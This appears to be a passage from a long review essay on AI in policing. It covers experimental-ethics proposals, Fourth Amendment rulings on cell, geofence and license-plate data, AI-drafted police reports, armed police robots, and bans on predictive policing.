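Joh proposes viewing such deployments as experiments on people, meaning unproven uses of an automated system to watch members of the public or intervene in their lives. The label is less provocative than it sounds, because Chicago's police described their own risk list as "experimental research" in their reply to the Inspector General.

Medical researchers who experiment on people must follow rules based on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by a US national commission. The report calls for respecting each person's choices, maximizing benefit and minimizing harm, and distributing the burdens fairly. Joh had already argued in *Reckless Automation in Policing* (2022) that ethical standards should govern the testing of automated decisions in policing, and the 2025 article turns that idea into a procedure.

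Before a trial, reviewers would ask whether the police need to test the tool on the public at all, and how it might affect vulnerable communities. During the trial, police would follow a written plan with a stated hypothesis and collect data that could disprove it. Afterwards, someone would have to evaluate the results, and a failed experiment would have to end.

Writing down the hypothesis first is the most valuable part. LASER began as a way to remove offenders from a neighborhood and later became a way to deter them, so an arrest could count as a success under the first aim and a failure under the second. If Chicago had committed in advance to judging ShotSpotter by whether it reduced shootings, nobody could later have counted a drug arrest at the scene of an alert as a success. The drawback of a strict rule is that a city would have to drop a program that missed its stated goal, or begin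 a new trial, even if the program might have helped in another way. Chicago's pilot list, for example, failed to reduce gun violence but may have helped police clear shootings.

Joh's procedure doesn't include a step for consent or require a comparison group, both of which a medical trial would normally have. A neighborhood can't consent the way a patient does, but a vote by its residents or their council might be the nearest substitute. Without a comparison group, even a clear hypothesis is hard to test. Los Angeles could easily have had such a group. The police extended LASER to a few areas each year from 2015, and if they had chosen the order by lottery, they could have compared the areas that had the program with those still waiting for it.

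Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist, takes a more favorable view of the technology in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (2021). He regards the forecasts as mostly familiar statistics and thinks they could in principle make policing more precise and reduce imprisonment. He accepts that the worries about accuracy, fairness and transparency are real, but notes that improving one can worsen another. He expects politics, rather than better software, to settle these trade-offs. The record in Chicago and Los Angeles partly supports him, because many of the worst failures were administrative: old risk scores, untrained commanders and missing definitions. Better management would have fixed those, but Chicago would still have had to decide whether to treat a likely victim as a suspect.

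Jessica Eaglin, a law professor, reviewed Joh's article for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship. She praised the change of perspective but doubted it would change what police departments do, particularly in Black and brown communities. She noted that research ethics rules often exist because scientists had abused people in marginalized groups, and that science has long served to keep such groups down.

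Chicago's experience partly supports her doubt. The city had an independent evaluation of its risk list by 2016 but kept using the list for three more years. It had the Inspector General's report on ShotSpotter in 2021 but kept the sensors for another three. Since the city already had evidence in both cases, Joh's duty to stop would have made a difference only if someone other than the police and the mayor had the power to enforce it. She does not specify in her article who that should be.

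## The Fourth Amendment, AI-written reports and armed robots

Chicago officers raised a constitutional question that *First Questions* leaves out when they cited a neighborhood's ShotSpotter alerts to justify a search. Joh makes her constitutional arguments in companion works: the 2016 article on surveillance discretion, the August 2018 draft on *Carpenter v. United States*, and two pieces on automation. Courts have to decide whether officers need a warrant to look in a police database and whether what they find there is enough to justify stopping someone.

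### Carpenter and the method of policing

FBI agents investigating a string of cellphone store robberies wanted to know where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been. Phones constantly connect to nearby cell towers, and carriers keep a record of each connection. The agents got Carpenter's records with a court order, which was easier to obtain than a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points covering about four months and showed that the phone had been near the robberies.

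Two older doctrines favored the government. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a bank or phone company, and drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. In 2018 the Supreme Court still held that obtaining the phone records was a search and that police need a warrant for such records except in urgent situations.

Joh was more interested in how the police got Carpenter's phone location data than in which other kinds of data are as revealing, the question she expected most commentators to ask. On her reading, the Court described a technique that was "superhuman, passive, and automated". By "superhuman" she meant work that people could do in principle but never would in practice. The FBI could have had agents follow Carpenter for four months, but that would have taken a large team, and the agents would have had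 to suspect him before the robberies. The carriers' records cost almost nothing and showed where he had already been. Since plate readers and threat scores work in much the same way, Joh took the decision as the Court's first hint of how it might judge police use of AI.

This is a generous reading. Joh concedes that the majority never explicitly made this claim, and the Court called its decision "a narrow one". The Court also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, which is a problem for Joh's reading because those cameras are also passive, automated and tireless. If the method alone had decided the case, the Court could not easily have exempted them. A more defensible version of her claim is that the method matters when it produces a record detailed enough to reconstruct someone's life. A network of thousands of cameras might produce such a record, though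 a single shop's camera can't.

### What Chatrie added

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but witnesses and video suggested the robber had been talking on a cellphone. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google had this data because hundreds of millions of people had turned on a feature that logged their location about every two minutes. It first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google gave them the three names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

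On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the Fourth Amendment has no such grace period. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug, she wrote, has still searched the house. She added that a short time window means little when the police can pick their two hours from a record of everything.

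That last argument helps Joh because, on that view, the danger lies in what the database allows the police to do, however little they take from it on a given day. The majority also stressed that the police could reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort". But it relied on facts specific to phones as well. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and many users treated Google's location log as a personal journal.

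Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), his conviction will probably survive anyway, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google has moved the location logs onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. The decision matters more for other databases, including license plate records.

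### Do police need a warrant to search plate records?

Before *Chatrie*, courts had "almost uniformly" found no search when police query a plate database, as a federal judge in Virginia wrote in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). Several federal judges had recently begun to disagree. The Virginia Court of Appeals found no search in October 2025 because the system "simply took pictures" of a car on public roads, according to a passage quoted in Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras*.

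Trial judges have disagreed since *Chatrie*. The law professor Orin Kerr reported the first ruling, from California in September, in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). Police investigating two kidnappings had checked two cities' Flock cameras and obtained four photographs from each city. The judge ruled that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because the police could not have recreated the suspect's complete route.

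Three weeks later, a judge in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion. In May 2026, a Tulsa County deputy had seen Melisa Kyle change lanes without signaling. Her car had a California plate, so the deputy looked it up in Flock's national database and found she had traveled widely. He pulled her over, questioned her about her trips, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence and called the lookup an "unconstitutional warrantless search", according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. Hill accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but objected to police cataloging people's movements for weeks and using the results for any purpose they liked.

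In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Lewis wrote that Flock records nothing until a driver passes a camera, and that a court "must rule on the facts as they are" without guessing what Flock might become.

The numbers give Lewis some support. Flock recorded Kyle's car just over 50 times in a month, or fewer than two times a day, while Carpenter's carrier logged him about 101 times a day and Google's feature typically made 720 records a day. Still, from 50 sightings across several states, the deputy learned a good deal about a woman he had no reason to suspect of anything worse than a bad lane change. The California judge's reliance on the small number of photographs is harder to defend, because *Chatrie* rejected the idea that police conduct a search only once they have collected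 enough information.

Lewis's approach is sensible for a judge deciding a single motion, but it leaves the police with an odd rule. If the density of the camera network matters, a lookup that was lawful in spring could become a search by autumn because the next county bought more cameras, and no officer would know when that had happened.

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that recent cases suggest plate readers are unconstitutional. Lewis's ruling two weeks later made that title look premature. Higher courts will have to settle the matter. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, heard argument on plate readers in July, and the Sixth Circuit has a case from Cleveland. According to Crocker's *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (2026), police there knew the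 make, model and color of a robber's car but not its plate, so they searched two databases for matching cars and found one that had been near the robberies. The Cleveland case resembles *Chatrie* more closely than Kyle's does, because the police began with a crime and no suspect. No Supreme Court decision or other nationwide rule yet requires a warrant for plate records, so in most places officers can still search them without one.

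### When a search result becomes suspicion

Kyle's case shows how databases widen what Joh in 2016 called surveillance discretion. Police never had enough officers to watch many people closely, but the deputy could look into a stranger's past month before turning on his lights. The deputy still picked out the car himself, so this was not automated suspicion. The Cleveland search comes closer because the database supplied the suspect.

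Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, examined how such information affects the standard for a stop in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015). Reasonable suspicion developed in cases where an officer was watching strangers and had to explain why their behavior looked wrong. An officer who can look up a stranger's record, associates and travels will usually find something to add to slightly odd behavior, which makes the unchanged legal standard much easier to meet. Ferguson also saw a possible benefit, since the same search might turn up an innocent explanation.

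Joh's *Automated Policing* cites Ferguson for the view that courts will probably accept human judgments informed by automated ones, because reasonable suspicion is a flexible standard. That seems likely, but the human judgment would be a weak safeguard. If the software picks a driver and the officer adds that he "appeared nervous", a court may focus on the nervousness and never ask how often the software is right.

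### Why deskilling matters to judges

Judges often defer to police because they regard officers as experts. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a minivan in Arizona partly because a Border Patrol agent thought the children in the back were waving in a strange, mechanical way. Most people would have ignored the waving, but the Court let the agent draw on his training and experience. He had found marijuana in the van.

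Joh argues that automation would undermine this judicial deference to police officers. If software decides which cars and people look suspicious, officers will get less practice at making that judgment and may eventually have little idea how the software reaches its conclusions. Judges who defer to those officers would then in effect be deferring to the company that supplied the software.

The argument is sound if officers have the expertise it assumes, but courts rarely ask how often an officer's hunches turn out to be right. Software could be tested for this, and if three in ten of its picks were right compared with one in ten of the officer's, losing the officer's skill would matter little. A judge would need those figures before deferring to either, and the histories of Chicago's risk list and ShotSpotter suggest that police will seldom have them.

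### Reports that software drafts

In 2019 Joh noted that Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, was interested in generating reports directly from its recordings. Axon launched such a product, Draft One, in 2024. Speech recognition software transcribes the camera's audio. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative with gaps for details the officer must supply. The officer edits the draft and signs it.

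At launch, Draft One used only the audio. If an officer saw a man reach for his waistband and said nothing, the draft would leave that out, and the officer would have to remember to add it. Officers can adapt by describing aloud what they see, but this also lets them supply the justification for a search during the search.

An officer explains in a police report why a stop was lawful, and the report is often all that a judge or prosecutor reads. Ferguson discusses this in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, which he first posted in 2024. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, judges use it to set bail, and defense lawyers use it to advise clients on plea offers. Most criminal cases end in a plea, so nobody may compare the report with the video or question the officer under oath. If an AI model drafting the report mistranscribed accented speech or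 filled a gap with a plausible but false detail, the error could affect all of those decisions.

AI software being tested by police in Heber City, Utah, wrote in a report that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. That mistake is easy to catch, but an officer at the end of a long shift is much less likely to notice that a draft describes a driver as "refusing" to answer a question the driver hadn't heard.

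The main selling point of AI-written reports is that they save time, but the best evidence doesn't show that they do. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 85 officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized police department, published in 2024 as *No Man's Hand*. AI assistance did not significantly change how long the reports took. Newer models may do better. There is much less evidence on accuracy, which matters more to defendants.

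Faster reports could also lead officers to make more arrests, which buyers of the technology may not intend. Joh points to research showing that the paperwork after an arrest, which can take several hours, influences whether officers make the arrest. Officers surely should make some of the arrests they skip, but others are for trivial offenses, where tedious paperwork has been a useful restraint.

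Utah and California both passed laws on AI-written reports in 2025. Utah requires a notice that AI helped write the report and a certification that the officer checked it. California also requires a notice and a signature, but makes departments keep the first AI draft and a record of the footage behind it. California's law is better because the first draft shows which words the AI wrote and which the officer changed, while a notice only gives a defense lawyer reason to be suspicious. EFF had reported earlier that year that Draft One did not normally save its drafts, so without a legal duty to keep them, this evidence would usually be lost. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further in 2024 and told police that they would not accept AI-written reports for the time being.

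### Armed robots

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. A human steered the robot and decided to detonate the explosive, so the robot exercised no judgment. The plate database in Kyle's case had more influence on an officer's decision.

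The Dallas killing alarmed people mainly because police had improvised a new way to kill. Joh argued that year, in *Policing Police Robots*, that lawmakers should settle whether robots may use force before police departments acquire them in numbers. *Automated Policing* imagines armed robots at protests and at encounters with people in a mental health crisis, supervised by people at a safe distance. The law generally allows police to kill when someone poses a serious threat to the officers or others. An operator two streets away is in no danger, which removes one of the usual justifications. A department that has to decide during a standoff whether it may use force this way will probably find a reason to use whatever it has.

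San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether police could use robots to kill. A California law requires elected officials to approve police policies on military-style equipment, and in 2022 the city's police proposed allowing robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at imminent risk. The police had no armed robots and no plan to fit any with guns, but they wanted the option of sending in a robot with explosives. The city's supervisors approved the policy eight to three on 29 November. After a week of protest, they reversed the decision, temporarily barred police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee.

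Police have a stronger case for keeping armed robots as an option than people who mocked "killer robots" allowed. If a man with a rifle has already killed five people and says he will kill more, sending officers around the corner to face him may get another person killed. Few people would say that Dallas should have done so on principle. But such events are extremely rare, and police could come to use the robots in ordinary standoffs, where waiting would work. San Francisco's draft let only a few senior officers make the decision, which would have helped. A rule that also barred using the robots against anyone who could be safely contained would keep the option for cases like Dallas and rule out most of what people fear.

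### Banning a use outright

Joh asks which uses of AI should be off limits. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to adopt predictive policing, became the first in the United States to ban it. The city council voted unanimously and also banned face recognition. The ban changed little for the police, who had already stopped using PredPol. The council can still approve a system if it finds, based on peer-reviewed research, that the system will protect civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to buy the software, whereas Chicago left it on the critics.

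The European Union's AI Act covers far more people but bans much less. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Each permitted use normally needs approval from a court or an independent authority.

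Whether the European ban applies to a system depends largely on the word "solely". Chicago's risk list calculated its scores automatically from people's records, so the ban could well cover it. A police force could try to avoid the ban by having an officer review each score, even if the officer nearly always agreed with it. Operation LASER would probably be allowed because analysts chose the names by hand. So would PredPol, because the ban covers only predictions about people. A European city worried about feedback loops would have to write its own rule, and Santa Cruz's would be a reasonable place to start.
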